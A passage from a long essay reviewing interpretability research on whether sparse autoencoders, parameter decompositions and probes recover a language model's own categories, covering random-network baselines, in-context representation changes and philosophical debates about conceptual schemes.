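Agreement between SAEs would not by itself show that a dictionary belongs to the network. Peng and colleagues' main comparisons used only TopK SAEs, which all favour concepts of the same shape if Hindupur and colleagues are right. Features that also appeared in ReLU SAEs and in designs such as SpaDE would be better candidates for the network's own categories. As with probes, a researcher would still have to test whether the network uses these features, since, as Shi and colleagues note, a feature may be easy to describe in words even if the network doesn't use it.

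Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models. About 11,000 features in the largest Gemini SAE, or roughly 8% of the dictionary, closely matched features in the largest Nemotron SAE, judging by the texts that activated them. A looser threshold gave 27,000. The matches included mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and the half-angle identities of trigonometry. They suggest that any system that describes things sparsely comes under pressure to adopt the same concepts, and that this could explain why nearly all human languages have words for "river", "knee" and "to drink". However, both models learned from text written by people who already had words for bearings and tariffs, so the shared concepts may come from that text.

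## Tests that change the network and keep the inputs

Two models may share features because they learned from similar text, and comparing more trained models will not show how much of any feature comes from that text. An experimenter can learn more by replacing the learned weights with random ones and keeping the text the same. On reading (a), where the weights are the scheme and the inputs are the content, this removes the learned scheme and leaves the content unchanged. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks did something similar for probes by randomising the labels.

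If an interpretability method scores 0.8 on both a trained network and a random one, the score is not evidence that the method has found something the trained network learned, because a network that has learned nothing gets the same score. Equal scores also don't show that the features found in the trained network are artefacts. Similarly, a medical test that comes back positive for everyone can't show whether a patient is sick or healthy.

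### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, choosing models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it:

- every weight redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it belonged to;
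- the same, but keeping the learned vectors that stand for tokens at the network's input and output;
- the model as it was before training began.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token's vector. "Cabinet" then had a different vector every time it appeared, so they expected scores no better than chance.

The SAEs used the TopK design with 32 active entries. For each of 100 entries per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on the texts that activated the entry. A language model also read texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the entry. The score is the probability that this model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

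On the largest model they studied, Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near 0.5. On the smallest models the random versions did worse, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. On measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations, the random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference.

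An explanation can name a broad category when the entry may be detecting a particular word. In a random version of the largest model, the explanation for one entry at layer 12 begins "Adjectives describing size", but the active token in all three of the top examples printed for it is "small". The trained model has a similar case at layer 8, where the explanation mentions economic concepts and business, and all three examples include the token "Development". Such a mismatch will not lower the score on the marking test much if the word is a good example of the category.

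Heap and colleagues tried to measure how abstract a feature is by calculating the entropy of an entry's activity across different tokens, using the texts that activate it most strongly. The entropy is zero if all the activity falls on "small" and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout because an entry that responds to noise can be active on any token, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract. In the largest model, only the trained version had entries that were both active on many tokens and well explained, which separates it from the random versions much better than the average scores do.

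They present the measure as a first attempt, and it would miss some abstract features. For example, an entry that responded to "bank" only when the word meant a financial institution would have zero entropy, even though a network would have to use context to draw that distinction.

### How a random network keeps the categories of its input

Suppose a token's vector is Dz, where D is a dictionary and z a sparse code. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives W(Dz) = (WD)z, which has a new dictionary, WD, and the same code. For example, let D contain (1, 0) for a tree and (0, 1) for a sidewalk, and let W turn these into (2, 0) and (1, 1). A scene with both becomes (3, 1), which is still the sum of a "tree" direction and a "sidewalk" direction. An SAE trained on the new vectors could find the two categories as easily as before, although W contains no learned information about either.

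A transformer does more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also tested small random networks that apply ReLU. These networks seemed to add sparse structure as well as preserve it. When the input was pure noise, an SAE could represent the network's output almost as sparsely as when the input was built from sparse features. Readable features in a random transformer could therefore come from the text or from the network's design, and the study leaves open which matters more.

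The SAE's entry for "small" is correct, because the random network does keep "small" apart from other tokens. The trained network may have inherited the same distinction from the tokenizer and then learned to use it, in which case the feature would belong to both the data and the model. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

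In a chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A rare word is already a sparse category in the input, but a useful chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, may not be. Comparing trained networks with random ones is therefore most informative for categories that the units of the input do not already supply.

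### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the dictionary directions stayed at random values throughout training. In another, the encoder vectors that detect each feature stayed random, so the SAE could learn only the dictionary directions and the thresholds at which features turn on. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

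They compared these with ordinary SAEs on several tasks. For probing, they chose the single entry that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a classifier on its value. For causal editing, they replaced parts of the code for "Paris" with the corresponding parts for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table gives results at layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, for SAEs with about 160 active entries.

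| What is random in the SAE | Variation explained | Probing with one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions, soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions, fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder vectors, fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automatic explanations, and the ordinary one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

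"Match" slightly overstates how well the baselines did. The headline figures use the best baseline for each task, and no single baseline in the table does well on all of them. Chance on the probing task is 0.5, so the gap between 0.721 and 0.659 is larger than it looks. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs on each side of a comparison.

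The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a real feature is usually almost at right angles to the starting point, and a soft-frozen direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to it. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that it is almost impossible for any of 73,728 such directions to match a given feature exactly, but partial matches can still be useful. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 reduced the editing score to 0.681, and fixing the directions completely reduced it much further.

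Fixed directions don't prevent an SAE from learning categories either, because the encoder can still learn which inputs activate each entry. If a category is the set of inputs it applies to, as Zhang and colleagues define a concept, a random direction can serve as an arbitrary name for a learned category. Random encoder vectors are a harder test of the categories, and with them only about 30% of entries had explanations that scored above 0.7. Even these entries took their input from a trained network, so some of their success may come from what the network had learned.

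The strongest evidence against relying on reconstruction comes from artificial data, for which the correct dictionary is known. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-entry vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 present in each vector, and gave SAEs the right dictionary size and the right number of active entries. When all features were equally common, a design called BatchTopK accounted for about 67% of the variation but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while another design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs tested accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones, as Peng and colleagues' recovery principle predicts. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs well with an almost entirely wrong dictionary, though TopK's success shows that this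 doesn't always happen.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

More targeted tests can show where a suspicious feature comes from. Many SAEs have "dense" entries, active on more than 10% of tokens, which researchers had suspected were by-products of SAE training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of these entries from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned far fewer dense entries. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary entries, the new SAE still learned dense ones, so the dense entries reflect something in the activations.

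That does not show that the network uses it. Sun and colleagues tested for use separately, for some entries. They found, for example, that removing one direction markedly changed how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, while removing some similar directions had a negligible effect.

Critics of SAEs have based a general argument on this gap. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe how the activations vary, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A method that analyses one layer's activations in isolation is designed to find features of the activations. The critics argue, for several reasons, that it cannot show which of these are also features of the model.

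Activations can inherit structure from the data even when the network does not use that structure. Suppose a network estimates the price of a house as a weighted sum of its floor area and number of rooms. In the data, the number of rooms rises with floor area along a curve, so the activations also lie along a curve. An SAE might divide this curve into flats, family houses and mansions, although the network does not sort houses into types.

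The SAE's dictionary may also differ from the network's even where both describe the same structure. An SAE might cover a curve for calendar years with 500 narrow entries, while later layers might read only 100 directions, closely spaced for recent decades and widely spaced for the Middle Ages. The shape of the curve doesn't show which years matter in later layers.

Finally, an SAE can miss compositional structure. Leask and colleagues showed that a large SAE tends to learn one entry for "blue square" rather than separate entries for "blue" and "square". If later layers use colour regardless of shape, the network's own features are colours and shapes. But the activations at this layer could be the same if later layers used the combinations instead, so adjusting the sparsity penalty is unlikely to show which features the network uses.

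Defenders of SAEs reply that the last two cases are harmless. An SAE that finds "red square" and "red circle" has found the right concepts but grouped them differently. Someone who wants the effect of "red" can combine the effects of the two entries. On this view, researchers have to translate the network's language into their own, and a translation need not copy the original's grammar. Researchers can deal with structure that the network does not use by testing each feature and dropping those that do not affect the output.

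The critics answer that this defence would work equally well for single neurons, which also contain all the information, grouped differently. They add that if researchers have to consult the later layers to find the right grouping, they have conceded that activations alone are not enough. The defenders respond that SAE entries, at their best, are readable, unlike neurons, and that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be a great achievement even without knowing how it arranges them.

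Both sides are right, but about different aims. Either grouping works for translation, just as "black" and "white" describe an Othello board as completely as "mine" and "yours". But the grouping matters for reading (b), which takes the dictionary to be the network's own scheme. The critics' argument shows that evidence for that reading has to come from how the network uses its activations.

### Decomposing the weights

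One proposed remedy is to decompose the weights instead, because they determine everything the network does with its activations. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of components, each built from two vectors, v and u. Given an activation x, a component computes v·x, which measures how far x lies along v, and outputs u multiplied by the result.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that such components add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed on any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. Components that meet these requirements are candidates for the network's mechanisms, and researchers could then define a feature by the mechanisms that use it.

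*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). An auxiliary network estimates the importance of each component at each token, from 0 to 1. VPD can then shrink each component to any fraction of its size between its estimated importance and 1, so it can delete a component with importance 0 but must leave one with importance 1 unchanged. If the estimates are right, the model's output should stay nearly the same whatever combination of fractions VPD uses.

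This is stricter than deleting all the unimportant components together. Suppose one component raises the probability of "is" and another lowers it by the same amount. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important. There are far too many combinations to try them all. VPD samples some at random and uses an optimisation procedure to search for the most damaging ones. Its training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

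β₁L(adversarial) + β₂L(random) + β₃L(importance) + β₄L(frequency) + β₅L(remainder)

The first two terms measure how much the output changes under the damaging and the random combinations. The importance term penalises high ratings. The frequency term adds a penalty for components that matter on many inputs, which favours splitting a component that does two unrelated jobs. The remainder is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.

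Earlier versions of the method had recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some spread over several parts of a network and some that worked on features in superposition. Researchers had also used them to find induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. The transformer in that case was trained on an artificial version of the task. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 10,000 components were in use after training, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token.

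With all its components at full strength, the decomposed model had an average prediction error of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the components rated as important raised the error to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training, so the deleted components contributed a good deal.

The ratings also fail under a search for damaging combinations of components. After 20 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs and the original network's was 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness would be desirable, but a divergence this large shows that components rated as unimportant can jointly severely disrupt the output. They also acknowledge in a footnote that one would first have to accept that networks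 beyond toy models have such mechanisms.

The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described its method, VPD, as "more-or-less ready" for use on models people care about. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used VPD to decompose one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They then asked a language model to find the intruder among five texts, four of which activated a given component. It succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. These figures come from a rival's test, which applied VPD to single matrices although it was designed to decompose a whole model. They still give reason to doubt that VPD is ready.

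Cao and colleagues' own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It trains an SAE and a set of weight components together, pairing each component with an SAE entry so that the component is on exactly when the entry is active. In Qwen, removing the components linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and, in one layer, traced a component active on names such as NBC and Fox to another that writes information about news in general.

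In exchange, ASPD's objective drops the requirement that the components add up to the weight matrix. The active components only have to reproduce the matrix's output on the activations it actually receives.

### How the inputs come back in

Weights, like activations, can be split in more than one way. For example, a matrix that copies a two-dimensional input unchanged is the sum of one component that reads and writes along (1, 0) and another that does so along (0, 1). It is also the sum of one component for the direction (1, 1) and another for (1, −1).

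The inputs can determine which pair needs fewer components. If every activation lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first pair needs one component per input and the second needs two. If every activation lies along (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. A method that selects for few components would then find different mechanisms in identical weights, depending only on the inputs it was given.

The published methods depend on inputs in this way by design. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the approach, defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour "per data point, over the training dataset". VPD learns its importance ratings from text, and its frequency penalty depends on how often each component matters in that text. Cao and colleagues state this dependence as a principle. They argue that weights alone do not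 specify which components the model uses, and that activations supply the missing constraint.

VPD still differs from an ordinary SAE. Its components have to account for the original weights and preserve the model's output, so structure in the data that the network ignores should not produce a component, which addresses the house-price case. But on reading (a), researchers can divide the weights into categories only relative to a body of inputs, even though the weights are stored separately from those inputs.

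Naming the components also requires inputs. A classifier's weights may separate two groups of inputs perfectly, but nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the groups are cats and dogs or healthy and diseased lungs. Whether the weights are dangerous could also depend on how they are used.

Experiments could test how much the choice of inputs matters for real networks. A researcher could decompose one model twice, once using legal documents and once using computer code, and count the components that match, as Peng and colleagues did for SAEs trained on different mixtures of text. She could also decompose a randomised copy of the model on the same text. If components appeared with both kinds of text but not in the randomised copy, there would be good reason to think they were part of what the network learned.

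## Tests that change the context and keep the weights

A language model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, but its activation at a word depends on the text before it. If that text announces a new product called Strawberry, the model should stop treating the word as a fruit. If earlier text can rearrange the model's categories more widely than this, a researcher who fits a probe or dictionary once is describing the weights in combination with the contexts she sampled.

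### Words on an invented grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated sequences such as "apple bird milk sand" by stepping repeatedly from a word to one of its neighbours. The language model Llama-3.1-8B received only the sequence and had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the current word counted as a valid prediction.

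Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations at layer 26 over its appearances in the latest 50 tokens, then used PCA to plot the 16 averages on a plane. They show the plot after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens. By 1,400, words that are neighbours on the grid lie next to each other in the plot. Ten fruits and vegetables arranged in a ring gave a similar result within 400 tokens. "Apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as the ring required.

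Park and colleagues measured the change with Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the average activations of neighbouring words. If "apple" is at (0, 0) and its neighbour "bird" is at (3, 4), the pair contributes 25. If "bird" moves to (1, 0), the pair contributes 1. The energy fell as the text grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. The improvement came later for larger grids, so the change does not occur at a fixed length of text.

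The new arrangement can exist alongside an old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two directions along which the activations varied most still showed the usual circle from Monday to Sunday, and the next two showed the shuffled ring. With enough text, the model's predictions followed the shuffled order.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement affects predictions. They changed the last word's position along the first two PCA directions to match another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. They describe this causal link as strong but incomplete.

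### A simpler explanation

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model can solve this task without a map of the grid. Induction heads are enough, because they let the model predict "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. Every step in the text joins two neighbours, so repeating an earlier step is always valid.

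Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which copy information about each word into the activation of the next. Arditi proposes that this copying produces the grid as a by-product. The previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so a word's average activation comes to contain some information about each of its neighbours.

For example, suppose the words form a ring and each starts with a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so that every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. Adding half of each neighbour's vector to every word raises the similarity to 0.67 for neighbours and 0.17 for words two steps apart, and leaves it at 0 for words further apart. Arditi did much the same with 16 random vectors on the grid, and PCA showed the grid after only one round of mixing.

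Experiments on Llama support this account. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible in the activations. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid. Accuracy was still about 0.85 when Arditi switched off 32 other heads chosen at random.

Arditi acknowledges gaps in the explanation. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, yet the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Real heads also transform the information they copy, whereas the toy calculation only adds it.

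### Whether the model uses the new arrangement

A model that had adopted new categories should be able to use them in more than one task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of rearrangement in four models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The researchers then put the sequence of words in a user's message and asked the models to continue it in their replies, which placed a few formatting tokens between the sequence and its continuation. The models struggled to name a valid neighbour, although their activations reflected the grid about as well as before.

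In a second test, the prompt followed the sequence with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. The models applied the rule to a new word correctly about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid and mostly did worse on larger ones. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of the sequence, some models exceeded 75%, so they could often work out the rule. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the new representations are largely "inert", meaning that researchers can decode them but the model makes little use of them in later tasks.

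In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) arranged the same 16 words on a grid and on a ring, then mixed sequences from the two. They report that when the mix was equal, Llama's activations represented both arrangements at once, in two sets of directions at right angles to each other. They argue that induction heads alone would have produced a single blend, and conclude that the model both retrieves earlier steps and represents the whole graph.

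Their main causal test is less decisive than it looks. They replaced the final activation for a text based on one graph with the activation for a text based on the other. In late layers, this shifted the model's predictions almost completely to the second graph, including to steps that never occurred in the first text. But the model had computed the replacement activation from the second text, where those steps could have occurred. The activation may have carried over a prediction that induction heads had already retrieved.

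Another of their tests partly avoids this problem. They computed the average difference between grid and ring activations on one set of texts and added it to activations from other ring texts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while adding random directions had almost no effect. The intervention worked much less well for individual steps that the text had not shown. The model therefore seems to have some general representation of which graph it is following, though probably not a full map.

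### Directions that reverse during a conversation

More natural text can change a model's representations too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe for "factuality" in the language model Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by each answer in turn, and the probe learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They fitted an "ethics" probe the same way. Both probes worked well when no other text came before the question.

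The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two questions with false answers, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Both directions reversed, so the first probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

The first probe might have learned to detect the answer expected of the model, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new factuality probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together. They tested it on a conversation about the model's consciousness, and on one in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. For each question, they calculated a margin by subtracting the probe's score for the incorrect answer from its score for the correct one. The total margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the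 conversation's topic, meaning that the incorrect answers scored higher overall.

The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy on each set of questions shows.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
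| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

Replaying a conversation the model had not written had much the same effect as a live exchange. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a conscious language model had somewhat more. A Gemma model with 12 billion weights behaved like the larger one, but one with 4 billion hardly changed.

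In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations along a direction that normally makes the model more likely to answer "yes". The push still had that effect after the consciousness conversation, but it made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. They tested only a small set of conversations. They also read the factuality scores after the answer had appeared, so those scores cannot show that the model used the direction to choose its answer.

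When a direction reverses, a researcher faces Davidson's problem of the ketch and the yawl. Either the direction no longer means "factual", or it still does and the model now treats different answers as facts. In the opposite-day conversation, the direction reversed for almost every answer. If it still meant "factual", the model would be wrong about nearly everything, so it is more charitable to read the direction as "the answer called for here". In the chakras conversation, the direction held steady for general facts, so it makes sense to say that only the model's treatment of chakras changed. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, partly because the direction reversed so readily when the speaker changed.

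### Dictionaries that take account of earlier text

SAEs process one activation at a time. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual training objective assumes that features at different tokens are independent and that an activation late in a text needs about as many features as an early one. Activations in the two language models studied fit neither assumption. In these models, 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in an activation, and activations varied in more dimensions as the text went on.

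Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier text and a new part at right angles to it. The calculation is the same as for erasing a direction, except that the method uses earlier text to choose the direction and keeps both parts. Only the new part has to be sparse and independent of what came before. They report that the predictable part recovers arrangements learned in context and separates the events in a story.

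The predictable part also reflects particular facts from earlier in the text, such as who is speaking, so much of it is content that the model has already sorted. Separating the predictable part from the new part therefore doesn't separate scheme from content.

*Priors in Time* replaces the SAE's objective, whereas *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the SAE's features and learns a timescale for each. The second paper found that the signal along a feature's direction often persists after the token that activated it, and that earlier feature strengths help reconstruct later activations. Both methods let a feature's strength depend on earlier text. Neither would show on its own that a direction's meaning had changed, as the factuality direction's may have.

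### A changing scheme or a stable rule

One of two possible readings of these results is that the model's scheme itself changes as it processes text. The text would then supply both the things to sort and some of the categories for sorting them, so there would be no fixed line between scheme and content. This resembles the image Wang borrows from Wittgenstein of a river whose water slowly reshapes its bed.

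On the other reading, the weights contain a stable, higher-order scheme of rules that assign roles to words in each context. English has such a rule for "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. Likewise, a model might always relate a word to its recent neighbours, whatever they are.

The second reading is trivially true if any rule counts, because fixed weights always compute activations from text by the same function. It is substantive only if the rule is much simpler than the whole network and works for new words and new kinds of text. It then predicts that the same few components will produce the new arrangement in every case. The first reading predicts that researchers will need a different description for each kind of context, and that a model will use its new categories in other tasks.

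Most of the evidence from word sequences favours a stable rule. Arditi identified the relevant heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, unrelated to the grid, and the same heads also mattered for the grid. The usual circle of weekdays persisted under the shuffled order, and Lepori and colleagues' models made little use of the new arrangements elsewhere. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on small algebra problems whose symbols have no fixed meaning. The models learned general mechanisms, such as recognising the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition.

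The conversations are harder to explain this way, because the improved factuality probe reversed even though it was trained on two kinds of context. But two is very few, and a rule that depends on the model's current role might still explain the results.

A researcher could settle the question by finding a rule in one kind of text and testing it in others. She could fit a simple formula to sequences from grids that predicts a word's activation from its usual activation and those of the words before it. She could also identify the components responsible, perhaps by parameter decomposition. She would then apply the formula, without refitting it, to new words, rings and ordinary conversations, and switch off the same components. If the formula still works and switching off the components returns the words to their usual arrangement, the scheme is stable and the text only supplies its inputs.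 If she has to find a new formula and new components each time, the scheme changes with the text.

The Othello experiments suggest a different set of labels for conversations. Let m be 1 if an answer fits the model's current role and −1 if it does not, and let t be 1 if the role calls for true answers and −1 if it calls for false ones. An answer is true when mt = 1. In ordinary text t is always 1, so a probe trained to detect truth may learn m instead and reverse on opposite day, as the first probe did. This explanation fits the second probe less well, because that probe classified general facts correctly in both settings. The activations must therefore also carry some information about truth itself.

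A researcher could label answers by whether they fit the current role, train a probe on some kinds of conversation and test it on the rest. If this probe still classifies answers correctly where the factuality probe reverses, the model's categories have stayed the same, and "factual" was the wrong name for one of them. If it reverses too, that would greatly strengthen the case that the scheme itself changes.

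## Translating a model's categories into human ones

A researcher who relabels a direction in a model's activations from "factual" to "fits the current role" has corrected a translation. Davidson held that translation is the only test of whether two conceptual schemes differ. Language models complicate this test because their output is already in English, but the activations that produce it are not in any language.

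### A world within

In a 2024 article, the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argued that a language model builds a world of its own. She started from Kant's view that the mind gives unity to what it receives. On her account, a model likewise combines its vectors into a coherent whole, whose parts get their meaning from their relations to one another. Nothing connects the model's words to things, so the result is "a world" rather than the world. She still counts the output as real language, not an imitation.

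Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees that the output is real language and thinks this rules out a separate "world within" the model. Such a world would be a conceptual scheme of the kind Davidson attacked, and we could detect one only through a general failure of translation. But we understand most of what models write. When a model invents a court case, we can call it a mistake only because we take the rest of the answer to be about real courts. Denson thinks a model's words refer to things indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. Their beliefs about the world shape the output as a whole, although training does not preserve those beliefs one by one.

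In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi replies that the mistake exists only by human standards, since the model produces a probable continuation whether the court case is real or invented. She argues that people and models share tokens but not an ontology (a view of what things exist). She also rejects Davidson's inference that whatever we can understand we can also translate. As she reads Kuhn and Feyerabend, they held that people can compare and learn frameworks they cannot translate. She therefore distinguishes three worlds: the machines', the humans', and a shared one that has to be constructed.

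Her distinction between understanding and translating is somewhat persuasive, since children learn a first language without translating it into another. Her account of error is less so. Whether a model processes an invented case just like a real one is an empirical question, and probes have recovered correct answers from activations when the model's own answer was wrong. Some errors are therefore detectable in the model's activations, though this doesn't show that its words refer to anything.

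Denson's argument covers only the output. He holds that vectors and words do not translate into each other at all, so there is no failure of translation between them. He compares the vectors to the electrochemical activity of a brain, which we do not expect to be fluent in a language. Yet interpretability researchers write sentences such as "this direction is active if and only if the subject is plural", and they can test them. The difficulty is knowing when such sentences together give a correct account of what the model represents.

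### From computation to belief

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or desiring that something is the case. A list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the system believes, aims at, or supposes for the sake of argument.

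Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he also allows generalised attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70.

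Translating a model's categories into human ones is a version of radical interpretation, in which an interpreter starts with no knowledge of what a speaker means or believes. Davidson's interpreter observes only behaviour. In 1974 David Lewis proposed a version in which the interpreter is given all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a brain. Researchers come close to having the equivalent facts about a neural network.

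They still need principles for inferring attitudes from those facts. Chalmers describes principles of information and principles of use, which correspond to Millière and Buckner's two conditions for representation. Principles of information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Principles of use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open, so many theories now combine the two.

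Probes identify what a model represents mainly by the information its activations carry, whereas causal tracing looks at how the model uses those activations. Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", disrupted the activations for the tower's name, and restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brought back the answer "Paris". Researchers can then alter that layer so that the model answers "Rome". The altered model also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower. We would expect anyone who believed the tower was in Rome to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but the altered model does not. Chalmers concludes that the method does not reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

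He finds gaps in the other methods too. Researchers can train a probe for a proposition only if they already know when it is true. SAEs don't require this knowledge, but their entries mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions, and some may not correspond to concepts at all. An entry that is active when a model flatters someone may reflect a disposition to flatter rather than the concept of flattery.

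### When a truth probe and a statement disagree

Suppose a model states that whales are fish, but a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones gives that sentence only a 0.04 probability of being true.

If a model writes "Whales are fish" and a truth probe gives the sentence a low score, the model may have a different concept of fish from ours. It may use "fish" for any animal that lives and swims in the sea, which makes the sentence true in the model's sense, while the probe was trained on texts that use the zoologists' sense. Or the model may use "fish" as zoologists do but have a different belief about whales, representing them as having gills. In that case, the probe is wrong about this sentence. The model may also share both our concept and our belief, and produce the sentence despite representing it as false, perhaps because it is writing dialogue for a sailor in a novel.

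A researcher can tell these readings apart by running further tests in a new conversation, without the novel.

| Test | Different concept | Different belief | Playing a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether whales are fish | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ask whether seals are fish | Yes | No | No |
| Probe the activation at "whale" for gills | No gills | Gills | No gills |
| Change an invented sea animal's activation from "gills" to "lungs" | Still a fish | No longer a fish | No longer a fish |

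Davidson's interpreter could ask the first two questions herself. Access to the model's internals matters most when the model might be playing a part, because it might also answer her questions in character. The last test also lets the researcher change one property of an animal while keeping the others fixed, which is hard to do in conversation.

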